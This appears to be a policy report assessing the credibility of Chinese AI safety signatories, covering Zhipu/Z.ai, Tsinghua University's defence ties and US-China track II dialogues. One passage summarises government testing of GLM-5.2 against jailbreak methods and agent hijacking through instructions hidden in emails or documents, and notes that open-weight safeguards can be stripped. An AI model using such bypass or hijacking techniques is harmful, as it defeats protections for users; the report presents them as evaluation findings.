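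Most of the newsletter is about sales abroad. According to OpenAI, Zhipu was offering governments and state-owned firms in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa their own national language models, hardware built with Huawei and advice on governance. It was promoting these as a "responsible, transparent and audit-ready" Chinese alternative. If OpenAI is right, a reputation for safety helps Zhipu win government customers. Its executives would then have a commercial motive for signing safety statements, as Western developers do.

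OpenAI was competing for the same customers. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) notes that OpenAI had launched its own programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, a month earlier. On Zhipu's military ties, the newsletter only repeated the reason given for the Entity List decision, so the newsletter and the rule amount to one source. OpenAI itself signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that same month.

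### What American government testers found

In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. CAISI did this and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, about level with an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

The safety results were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published methods for bypassing refusals. It refused none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits for known software flaws but stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured how willing the model was to answer and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The model did well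 against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, and none of the publicly known attacks worked.

Z.ai had published no results on safeguards, hacking ability or hijacking. Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum for what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2. The exploit tasks come close to the red line on cyberattacks that Zhang signed in Beijing, although security researchers also write exploits, and writing one is not the same as using it.

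CAISI published results that favour Z.ai, though it might be expected to stress faults, since its reports compare Chinese models with American ones and it is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the Entity List. It explained its methods in detail, and other laboratories can download the same model and repeat many of the tests, whereas nobody outside government can check the reason for the listing in this way.

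### Counting the sanctioned signatories

One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments, and it has been on the Entity List since 16 January 2025. Senior staff from three AI companies signed the Beijing red lines, and at least one of those companies, Zhipu, has since been listed.

Chinese developers have also signed voluntary safety commitments at home, but it is harder to count how many of those signatories the US has listed, because the Section 1260H list and the Entity List change at different times and rest on different accusations. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Defense issues updated Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2025) put the 1260H list at 134 entities in January 2025, after six removals. The Entity List often names subsidiaries separately, as it did with Zhipu's. A reliable count would check every signatory and its subsidiaries against both lists on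 the same day. Without one, there is little evidence for claiming that most of the domestic signatories are military companies, or that few are.

### The September 2026 accusation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Z.ai and five other Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun) of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

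The agencies also said that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in Daily Maverick's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026). Awareness does not imply that the government ordered the practice, and "likely" means that the agencies are not certain it knew. The advisory also warned that distillation strengthens China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks, according to IIPLA's *U.S. Officials Accuse Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft*. This is a claim about the effects of copying, not an allegation that the six companies work for the army.

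China hit back the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and IIPLA quotes an official named Mao calling for the two countries to cooperate more on AI. When the White House made a similar charge in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected "baseless allegations" and said Beijing took protecting intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation*.

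If the agencies are right about Z.ai, their finding weakens its general credibility, because a company that breaks its competitors' terms of use on a large scale may also break voluntary promises. But the finding is weak evidence about whether Zhang's warnings are sincere, since a developer can copy a rival's model to catch up and still think the race is dangerous.

### Checking a sanctioned company's promises

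Outsiders can check some of the Seoul commitments much more easily than others.

| Promise at Seoul | What outsiders can examine | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether the document exists | None by 3 June 2026 |
| Measure risks, including misuse | The company's test results, and independent tests of its models | No safeguard results from Z.ai for GLM-5.2; mixed results from CAISI |
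| Say which risks would be intolerable | Thresholds in the framework | No framework in which to find them |
| Hold back a model that exceeds the thresholds | Release decisions, set against the thresholds | Impossible to judge without thresholds |

The sanctions do not excuse the missing framework, because they restrict what Zhipu can obtain from the United States but not what it can publish. They may hinder closer checks, such as joint testing by American evaluators and Z.ai's engineers before a release. Evaluators can test models after release without the company's cooperation, as long as it keeps publishing them, but by then nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

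The Seoul commitments did not rule out military customers, and several American signatories have them, so the Entity List decision is not evidence that Zhipu broke its word. Zhipu's failure to publish the framework it promised does count against it. Testing Zhipu's models cannot settle the allegation of military ties, because tests do not show who paid for a model.

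## Tsinghua University: what an employer's military research says about its professors

More of the well-known Chinese participants come from Tsinghua University than from any other institution. They include the IDAIS founders Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhipu AI began at Tsinghua, which also houses CISS and the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan runs. If Tsinghua's military ties discredited its staff, critics could use that single argument to dismiss much of the Chinese side.

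Tsinghua's ties are better documented than those of BAAI or Zhipu. Most of the evidence comes from ASPI, two US House committees and a security company, and it concerns laboratories, students, contracts and an internet address. Whether any of it counts against a particular professor is a separate question.

### Defence laboratories and weapons scholarships

ASPI's tracker has an entry on Tsinghua. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, holds a copy of the tracker's data, *China Defence Universities*, which includes the text of the entry but not its risk rating. Joske (2019) explains in *China Defence Universities Tracker* that ASPI worked mainly from Chinese-language pages published by universities and government agencies. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Chinese institutions themselves, which makes it hard to dismiss as foreign speculation.

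ASPI lists eight defence laboratories at Tsinghua. Three are joint laboratories with the arms and aerospace industry, including one with an institute that develops air-to-air missiles. Another three work on radiation imaging, high-precision navigation and precision instruments. The last two are a "High-End Laboratory" for military AI and a laboratory for military-civil fusion in advanced technologies.

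Tsinghua had 390 research institutions of all kinds in spring 2018, so the eight make up about 2 per cent of them. That figure understates the military's presence, because ASPI says the military has also funded other, unnamed laboratories at the university. The entry also records several other ties.

| Tie | Date |
|---|---|
| Agreement to supervise doctoral students from the engineering university of the PLA's missile force | 2004 |
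| Secret-level clearance for classified research | 2007 |
| Joint supervision by SASTIND, the government agency for the defence industry | Since at least 2012 |
| Cooperation agreement with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons | 2014 |
| Joint base for training postgraduates with that academy's materials institute | 2016 |

According to Joske, when SASTIND supervises a university, it signs agreements with other authorities under which it helps the university set up defence laboratories, pays for research in defence-related fields and helps staff join military projects. The university still answers to the Ministry of Education.

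The scholarships are the most direct link to weapons. Each year the nuclear weapons academy and the defence conglomerates sponsor about 200 Tsinghua postgraduates, roughly a tenth of the national total, and the students must then work for their sponsor for five years. Some Tsinghua professors are therefore training future weapons engineers, probably knowingly.

Most of these details are from 2018 or earlier. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* describes a larger tracker with deeper analysis of 60 high-risk institutions, so the copied entry is no longer ASPI's latest work. Later evidence from Congress does not indicate that Tsinghua has withdrawn from defence research.

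### Tsinghua's own words on military-civil fusion

ASPI's entry quotes a phrase about the university's "fine tradition" of serving national security and defence, and says it is creating new platforms to support military-civil fusion. The two laboratories for military AI and advanced technologies appear to be two of these platforms. ASPI lists them alongside the working laboratories, but *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP, mentions only a plan to build them. A plan shows that the university wanted to do military AI research, but not that it has produced any.

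The committee's staff found more recent statements at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen. In 2023 the school budgeted 9.3 million yuan, about $1.3 million, for activities that included military-civil integration projects, ground support systems for aircraft, and robotics. Tsinghua publicised an article in Party-controlled media that praised the school's "irreplaceable role" in overcoming bottlenecks in military research. The school then republished the article in English without the references to military and defence research.

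The staff concluded that the school wanted to hide its military role from foreigners. That reading is reasonable and fits Joske's finding that many Chinese defence laboratories leave "defence" out of their English names. Those belonging to the Ministry of Education often call themselves "B-category" laboratories, as Tsinghua's precision instruments laboratory does. A foreign scientist who prepares for a dialogue by reading the English website may therefore miss much of the university's military work. But a university's press office, not its computer scientists, usually decides what goes on its website.

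### The Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute

In 2015 Tsinghua, the Shenzhen city government and the University of California, Berkeley, agreed to found TBSI, a joint research institute in Shenzhen. Tsinghua and Berkeley each had four seats on its board, and the city had three. By 2018 the city had committed at least $220 million.

House staff searched the institute's publications for co-authors at the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities that spend about half their research budgets on defence. They counted 107 publications with the Harbin Institute of Technology, 81 with Beihang University and 129 with the other five. Some of the work had an openly military purpose. For example, a project with the Shenzhen graduate school on underwater optical communication described how submarines, ships and divers could exchange information. Some other publications had funding from the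 PLA's National University of Defense Technology or from a national defence research programme.

The institute also worked with military suppliers. It signed a $19 million research agreement with a subsidiary of Tsinghua Tongfang and gave that subsidiary priority in commercialising the results. Subsidiaries of Tongfang have contracted with the PLA Navy. TBSI's first contract after opening its technology transfer office was with Visbody, which makes body-scanning systems and sells China's Armed Police a health-monitoring system for soldiers.

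Anyone can check the co-authorships, so they are strong evidence that TBSI worked closely with defence universities, but they are weaker evidence of what the army gained. The staff wrote that the institute's work raised "serious concerns" about its contribution to military modernisation, but this does not show that a particular result was used in a particular weapon. Their table of joint publications also omits the institute's total output, so a reader cannot tell what share of it these papers made up.

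Berkeley told the committee in 2024 that it had begun to give up its ownership. *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, lists TBSI among eight joint institutes that American universities had closed.

### The scanning of Alaskan networks

The hacking allegation comes from Recorded Future's *Chinese Cyberespionage Originating From Tsinghua University Infrastructure* (2018). Analysts at the security company were studying a hidden program on a web server linked to the Tibetan community when they noticed 23 attempts to connect to it from a single internet address, in a block registered to Tsinghua. Someone had also used that address to systematically test whole ranges of addresses in Alaska for weaknesses. It made more than a million connections to networks there between 6 April and 24 June 2018, including those of the state government, its natural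 resources department and several telecommunications companies.

Recorded Future could tell which address the scans came from, but not who was behind them. The address was probably either a gateway that many machines share to connect to the internet or an entry point for remote users. If it was an entry point, the person responsible could have been off campus. In Alaska Public Media's *Walker administration doubles down as cyber security experts warn of China's threat* (2018), Priscilla Moriuchi, who supervised the research, said there was no question that the scanning came from the university, but it was unclear whether students had done it or someone had acted at the government's behest.

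Recorded Future nonetheless judged, with "medium confidence", that the Chinese state had directed the scanning. Its main reason was timing. Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, led a trade mission to China in late May. The scanning increased shortly before the delegation arrived, dropped during the visit and rose sharply as the delegates left. It rose again in June after Walker said he would raise the trade dispute in Washington. The same address probed organisations in Kenya, Brazil and Mongolia, where China was investing in infrastructure. It also probed the German carmaker Daimler the day after the company blamed trade tensions for a cut in its profit forecast.

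This pattern is suggestive, and the Alaskan part is hard to explain as chance. The other matches are weaker evidence. By Recorded Future's own account, China's Belt and Road investment programme covered 65 countries, so an indiscriminate scanner would have hit several of them in any given month. The company also cited the Tsinghua hacking team's second place in a leading international contest in 2016 as a sign of the university's capabilities, but that result also shows that Tsinghua had students who could have done the scanning themselves.

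Recorded Future also did not show that anyone had broken in. It found no malware in the Alaskan networks. On the Tibetan server, none of the 23 attempts used the signal that would have activated the hidden program. Either the operator made mistakes or, as the company acknowledged, the program belonged to somebody else.

A Tsinghua official who would not give his name called the allegation "baseless" but said he had never heard of it, according to *Chinese hackers targeted Alaska firms, government after trade mission, say researchers*, a Reuters report in ArcticToday. The FBI declined to comment. Walker's office said the scanning was routine and that it did not believe the activity came from China. Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, found this dismissive, since anyone could look up the address and see that it belonged to Tsinghua.

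Later accounts often omit the qualifications. *China’s military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, published in ASPI's *The Strategist*, links Tsinghua's servers to "cyberattacks around the world", including attacks on Tibetan dissidents. Recorded Future had documented scanning and failed connections. Recorded Future's report is moderate evidence that someone used Tsinghua's network to spy for the state, but it is not evidence about what the university's AI scientists were doing.

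### Whether Tsinghua is on a US list

Tsinghua does not appear to have been on the Entity List in September 2024. House staff wrote then that the Commerce Department had blacklisted Tianjin and Sichuan universities, which also had joint institutes with American partners. In the same sentence they described Tsinghua's defence work but did not say the university was blacklisted. They were looking for blacklisted partners, so they are very unlikely to have left out Tsinghua, the most famous partner, if it had been listed.

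This does not settle Tsinghua's position in 2026. A current check would have to cover the Defense Department's list of foreign research institutions of concern (the Section 1286 list) and later additions to the Entity List. The 1260H list is less relevant because it covers companies.

If Tsinghua is still off the Entity List, the list is a poor guide to the strength of publicly known military ties. BAAI is on it although the US government named no military customer, while Tsinghua was apparently absent despite having eight known defence laboratories and a security clearance. The government may know more about BAAI than it has published, or it may have avoided listing a university with so many American partners. Either way, critics cannot infer that a listed body has closer military ties than an unlisted one.

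### From the university to its professors

In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative news site The Daily Wire, Stoll treated Tsinghua's military ties as evidence about Xue Lan, who was to speak at an event with the American senator Bernie Sanders. She described Xue as closely linked to the Communist Party, then set out Tsinghua's work with the military, the scanning in Alaska and the defence companies that recruit its graduates. She cited no military work by Xue himself.

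Military research by some Tsinghua professors is easy to document. South China Morning Post's *China’s new interception radar ‘can track 10 hypersonic missiles at Mach 20’* names Zheng Xiaoping, of the department of electronic engineering, as the leader of a team that built a radar for tracking incoming missiles. The team published a paper on the radar. IDAIS does not list Zheng as a signatory.

That list gives Tsinghua posts for five signatories. It gives no affiliation for another, Fu Ying, who was the founding chair of Tsinghua's CISS.

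| Signatory | Post at Tsinghua | Statements signed | Personal military work in the evidence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the College of AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | None |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | None |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College; director of the Institute for AI International Governance | Beijing, Venice | None |
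| Tang Jie | Professor of computer science | Venice | None at Tsinghua; the US government alleges military work by his company, Zhipu |
| He Tianxing | Assistant professor in Yao's institute | Venice | None |

The entries in the last column offer only limited reassurance. ASPI's entry and Recorded Future's report do not name any Tsinghua professor, and House staff describe the researchers in their TBSI examples by role rather than by name. These investigators were examining an institution, so it is unsurprising that they did not name individuals.

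A proper check on a professor would start with the grants acknowledged in their papers, then look at patents, defence prizes and membership of military advisory committees. Chinese sources can disclose a surprising amount about such ties. Joske cites a professor at Tianjin University who won a technology prize from the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and a scientist at Hunan University whom the ministry had appointed as an expert. Finding nothing in a thorough search would be real evidence in a professor's favour, though it could still miss secret work.

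### Andrew Yao

Yao is the most important of the five for the dialogues because he helped found IDAIS and took part in its 2025 meeting in Shanghai. Besides the two Tsinghua bodies in the table, he heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where his colleague He Tianxing also works.

Yao's ties to the state include a senior post at a public university. His IDAIS biography lists only academic posts and the Turing Award, with no government advisory role or defence project. A short biography for a safety meeting might well omit such work, so this is only weak evidence that he has done none. On the ladder of ties, Yao belongs on the rungs for state funding and for an employer that does military research. There is no documented reason to place him on the rung for people who have worked for the army themselves.

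Most of the defence research at Tsinghua is far from Yao's field, theoretical computer science, which has no obvious connection with missile guidance or radiation imaging. Neither of his Tsinghua bodies appears among the eight laboratories. Military AI is the exception, because Yao is dean of the College of AI and Tsinghua planned a military AI laboratory. ASPI does not say which department the laboratory was to belong to.

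If the laboratory belonged to Yao's college or drew its staff from there, he would share responsibility for its work as dean, and the university's tie would be partly his. If it belonged to another department, he would have no more to do with it than most of his colleagues. The laboratory's staff list or the affiliations on its papers could settle the matter. Without either, the overlap in subject is a reason to look further into his case, not a finding against him.

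### Whether the employer's ties are enough

Critics reply that asking whether a given professor has a military contract may be the wrong test, because the army can use a civilian laboratory's results without signing one. *Transparency and Trust* (2026), Senate testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, argues that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell purely academic work from work that may serve the state. It adds that Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to assist the intelligence services on request. On this view, the system connects every professor to the army, regardless of the professor's own record.

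This reasoning suits FDD's purpose, which was to advise Congress on foreign money in universities and access to sensitive research. FDD recommended extra visa screening for students and researchers from universities that support military-civil fusion, and warned against treating all Chinese students and scholars with suspicion. Screening by employer makes sense when the danger is that knowledge will leak, since a physicist with no military contract can still pass what she learns to a colleague who has one.

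A public warning about AI carries a different risk. When Yao signs a statement that AI systems should not copy themselves without human approval, he transfers no technology, and readers can judge the argument. They still need to know whether he means it and was free to refuse, and a missile laboratory elsewhere on campus is weak evidence about either.

The intelligence law applies throughout China, so it does not help to distinguish Tsinghua's professors from anyone else there. Joske also notes that the law binds everyone, but adds that institutions with strong military and security links account for a disproportionate share of known espionage cases. He recommends judging the risk of each collaboration by the strength of those links. The same approach could apply to people, with more weight on a professor's own grants and projects than on the name of the university.

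The employer test, if applied evenly, would also count against Americans. Berkeley part-owned TBSI for years, and House staff found that 14 Berkeley academics had worked on federal research grants worth more than $18.5 million while teaching at the institute. Some of that money came from the US Navy and the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Stuart Russell, who convened IDAIS with Yao, is a Berkeley professor. Few people would discount his warnings because of his colleagues' grants or Berkeley's share in TBSI.

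Critics can answer that Tsinghua, unlike Berkeley, takes orders from a ruling party. House staff make this contrast explicitly, and it is fair, but it changes the argument. If the problem is Party control, it would be the same at a Chinese university with no defence laboratories, and the missiles, scholarships and Alaskan scans add little to the case against a professor's independence.

### Who would be left

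Most of the Chinese scientists whom foreigners are keenest to meet would fail a test based on their employer's military ties. Joske counted 61 universities that had come under SASTIND supervision agreements, including Tsinghua and Peking University, and more than 150 with clearance for classified work. The larger group is only about 5 per cent of China's roughly 3,000 higher education institutions, but it includes the country's strongest research universities.

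The effect on IDAIS would be drastic. It lists seven signatories with posts at mainland Chinese universities: the five Tsinghua professors above, and Huang Tiejun and Yang Yaodong of Peking University. All seven would fail, and so would Fu Ying because of her role at CISS. Organisers could not easily replace them with equally prominent scientists from other universities, because many of those universities also have defence agreements or clearances.

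Yao has signed safety statements and has no documented military project, while Zheng Xiaoping has built a missile-tracking radar. Someone deciding which of them to invite, or what to discuss with them, would want to know this. A critic might accept the result above and still argue, consistently, that a country that merges its universities with its army no longer deserves the benefit of the doubt, but that argument treats Yao and Zheng alike.

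## Security dialogues: retired officers, former diplomats and an intelligence-linked think tank

Organisers of the IDAIS meetings invite Chinese scientists for their technical standing, whatever their ties to the state. The dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS is about weapons and war, so both sides recruited people who had worked in defence, diplomacy or the armed forces. The Chinese team has included retired PLA officers, staff of PLA universities and a researcher from a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. These ties are closer than any documented for Andrew Yao, and most of the evidence for them comes from CISS's own website.

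### Fourteen rounds since October 2019

Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, started the dialogue, as Xiao and Zhu (2024) recount in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*. At a public event in January 2025, Xiao recalled that Brookings had approached Fu after a conference session on AI in July 2019 (transcript in Brookings, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Chris Meserole, who helped launch the project at Brookings, said at the same event that he had feared an arms race in which neither government understood the other's intentions. He hoped the two countries could work out norms that others would then adopt, as he thought had happened with nuclear non-proliferation.

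Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the teams had met 14 times by June 2026. That is two more rounds than Li counted. The teams usually meet twice a year in a third country, and met online during the pandemic. Between 30 and 40 people attend. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, have funded the meetings.

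The organisers published nothing for the first few years. Before the first rounds, the two sides exchanged written memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how each side expected AI systems to fail. He argued that an army has a reason to cut corners if it believes its rival is ignoring the technology's faults, and that the memos made that belief harder to hold. The organisers also held war games, which Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, helped design. She wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident and the players cannot tell which country it belongs to. When the two groups met in person, she put Chinese and American players on the same team.

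The early rounds covered how autonomous weapons identify targets, what data developers train them on and whether they comply with the laws of war. The subjects have since moved closer to those of IDAIS. In Munich in February 2025, the teams discussed the meaning of "catastrophic" and "existential" risk, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). In Dubai that November, they discussed loss of control and the danger from non-state groups, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

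### The Chinese team

Fu Ying is the founding chair of CISS and the best-known person on the Chinese side. She was vice foreign minister, ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to the biography published with her *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She spoke at the Munich round in 2025. AI Safety in China reported that she called for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference a year later.

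In April 2024, CISS listed 17 members of its team in *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Most of them study international relations at civilian universities or think tanks. A critic might single out five for their current or past posts or their employers.

| Member | Post, according to CISS | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Weidi | Retired senior colonel; former research fellow at the PLA's National Defense University | Personal, past |
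| Zhang Ling | Retired senior colonel; former associate professor at the same university | Personal, past |
| Liu Chong | Head of the international security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | Employer affiliated with state security |
| Xu Yuan | Professor of humanities and social sciences, Beijing Institute of Technology | Employer is one of the "Seven Sons" defence universities |
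| Li Qiang | Director of the Military Law Institute, China University of Political Science and Law | Works on a military subject at a civilian university |

The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". They could be serving officers or officials, or scholars who fear trouble at home or with American visas. Outsiders cannot tell how close their ties to the state or military are. This is a weakness in CISS's otherwise unusual openness, because the people with the closest ties would have the most reason to ask for anonymity.

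The American team has a similar background. Colin Kahl, who led it for several years, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. Tucker Hamilton, who co-chaired a session in Munich, used to run AI testing for the US Air Force. Jackie Kerr of the Pentagon's National Defense University co-moderated a session at the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, according to CISS (2024). She worked for the university at the time, so her tie to the military was closer than those of the two retired Chinese colonels. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, the American AI developer, also took part in Bali and Munich.

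One member of the Chinese team has criticised this mix of people. In an article for China-US Focus, Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, wrote that most participants in recent track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. They thought too few people from science and industry took part, and that the talks could therefore narrow to geopolitics and neglect the technical side of AI safety.

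### Staff of PLA universities

The clearest evidence of a current military tie comes from a seminar that CISS held for the Chinese side on 25 September 2021. The attendees included experts from two PLA universities, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), and from a research centre of the state defence electronics group CETC. Zhu Qichao of NUDT chaired the meeting. CISS (2021) called him the "project lead" and reported that he presented the project's objectives and assigned tasks to the Chinese team members. Chen Qi of CISS was co-lead.

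The Chinese team in 2021 therefore included PLA university staff, one of whom helped direct its work. Zhu's own job tied him to the military, because he studied defence technology and strategy at NUDT, an army institution. It is less clear whether he was a serving officer, since CISS gave him an academic title but no rank, and PLA universities employ civilians as well as officers.

The seminar took place a month before the fifth round with the Americans, but it does not establish who attended that round. Xiao has said that the Chinese side draws on more than 20 experts, not all of whom attend every meeting. Zhu is not on the 2024 list. He may have left the project, contributed only from Beijing or chosen not to be named. There is still good reason to think that the PLA had a hand in the Chinese positions, at least in 2021.

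A similar dialogue, whose members met in Thailand in May 2024, may have included serving officials. An American participant told DefenseScoop that "a Chinese official" had suggested a 75 per cent safety level in an earlier session on acceptable error rates for weapons. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, he asked whether the loss was "one dead American". He may have been joking. The participant may also have used "official" loosely, so the anecdote is weak evidence about who attends.

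### The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations

Liu Chong works for CICIR, a Beijing foreign affairs think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. In Bali, he was one of three keynote speakers in a session on the official AI talks, a month after the two governments met in Geneva. The participants concluded that the official talks should focus on shared concerns and include more technical exchanges.

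If CICIR is effectively part of the ministry, Liu belongs on the top rung of the ladder, with employees of intelligence services. If the ministry only supervises it, his tie is institutional. Either way, nothing in CISS's account indicates that Liu recruited spies, which is different work from analysing foreign policy. But an American at the Bali meeting could reasonably assume that Liu's report on it would reach the ministry.

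State security officials are interested in the subject of the talks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. The quotation comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Chen's interest gives the ministry a reason to collect information at these meetings. It also gives American participants a reason to want someone from CICIR there, if they hope to persuade Chinese leaders that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident.

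### Why organisers want official ties

The organisers openly acknowledge their contacts with government. Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept them informed of the project's progress. CISS also does research for the Chinese ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), a report on its parallel dialogue with Europeans. The report recommends inviting observers from defence and foreign policy institutions to future meetings. By IAPS's definitions, a round that officials attend comes close to track 1.5, even if they only listen.

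Xiao says such contacts are needed because of an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety researchers hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, but governments make policy and manage crises. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, said on a 2026 Brookings podcast that officials do not have time for 100 hours of discussion or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders to explore ideas that they can later adopt or ignore.

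In the Thailand series, the American team met Pentagon officials before the 2024 round and planned to see them again afterwards. One participant, a former senior official, said people like him could talk to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer", and hoped the Chinese did the same. A Chinese participant whom officials would not listen to would be of little use in this arrangement. Xu Weidi's past PLA career is a reason to invite him, because he can explain how officers think and may still be able to reach some of them.

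A participant with state or military ties can be useful without being independent. An American who wants to know what the PLA would accept learns more from someone who reports its views accurately than from an independent thinker who does not know them. The ties become a problem when a participant presents an official position as a personal judgement, or when listeners assume that a participant's own view is official.

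### Intelligence gathering and scripted positions

Critics worry that the Chinese side uses the meetings to collect intelligence. The former senior official in the Thailand series was sure that every meeting included somebody "whose job it is to collect information on us". He said that was fine because the Americans wanted to convey information, and an intelligence report would get it to the Chinese leadership faster than other routes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he completely understood the critics but walked into each meeting "with my eyes wide open".

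This is a good answer for messages the Americans intend to send, such as their view of how to investigate a weapons accident, but it is less convincing for what they might reveal unintentionally, which is the danger IAPS raised. It also does not cover recruitment. Meserole credited side conversations and dinners with building much of the trust between the teams, but those dinners would also let an intelligence officer learn which former officials were short of money or unhappy with their government.

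The exercises are designed to be revealing. Schneider said that the scenarios each side proposed showed what it considered most dangerous, and that both teams learned a great deal from the differences between the two sets. An intelligence analyst would want the same information, but both sides receive it, and the organisers regard such mutual understanding as the purpose of the meetings.

The other worry is that the Chinese participants recite official positions. They sometimes do, and on definitions both teams agreed to. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams did not look for a shared definition of each term but compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published. The Chinese half, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), quotes the PLA's dictionary of military terms and a working paper that China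 had submitted to the United Nations. According to that paper, an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon is one that meets at least five criteria:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human can intervene or control it at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It can learn and extend its functions beyond what humans expect.

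A killing machine with an off switch would fall outside this definition. CISS reproduces it without objection.

The team did go beyond official texts on "meaningful human control", a phrase that arms control campaigners often use. Instead of leaving the entry blank, CISS explained that this was not an official military term in China and gave its own understanding, in which a human confirms each critical step, such as verifying a target and launching a strike.

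The January 2025 event gives some idea of which subjects the Chinese panellists felt free to discuss. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would produce artificial general intelligence and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Xiao said that Chinese experts argued fiercely over the question. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, nobody answered at first. Schneider eventually said that Washington had published its policies and that the Americans were still waiting for similar statements from the Chinese side. The Chinese panellists added nothing. Asked about an arms race, Lu gave the official position that China was restraining itself.

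The silence about military AI fits the mild version of the concern about participants' independence. Because the event was public, that silence may be weak evidence of what happened in the closed rounds. The crude remark about a dead American does not sound scripted.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Supporters' best example of influence is a principle that the two teams agreed on before their presidents did.

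| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams believe humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 14 May 2024 | The two governments discuss AI in Geneva |
| August 2024 | Brookings and CISS publish their glossary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
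| November 2025 | The thirteenth round discusses AI and nuclear weapons, building on the Lima agreement |

Brookings published the shared view seven months before the Lima meeting, so nobody invented it afterwards to claim credit. By then the teams had been reporting to their governments for years. But there is no evidence that an official in either capital read about the idea in one of those reports and proposed it to a president.

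People involved in the dialogue differ in how much influence they claim for it. Kahl said the teams were "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed the principle, which implies little more than that the endorsement came after the teams' work. Meserole saw some evidence for his theory that norms can start between two countries and then spread. Forrest, who paid for much of the work, made the strongest claim, that progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is doubtful, because the glossary appeared after the teams had agreed on the principle, and the Chinese entry on meaningful human control deals with autonomous weapons and does not mention nuclear launches.

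The idea may instead have passed from government to the dialogue. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear launch decisions. Kahl, who later led the American team, was then in charge of policy at the Pentagon. If he or others presented an existing American position, the dialogue's contribution was showing that Chinese experts could accept it. That would still be useful, because a president is more likely to propose a joint statement if he expects the other side to agree.

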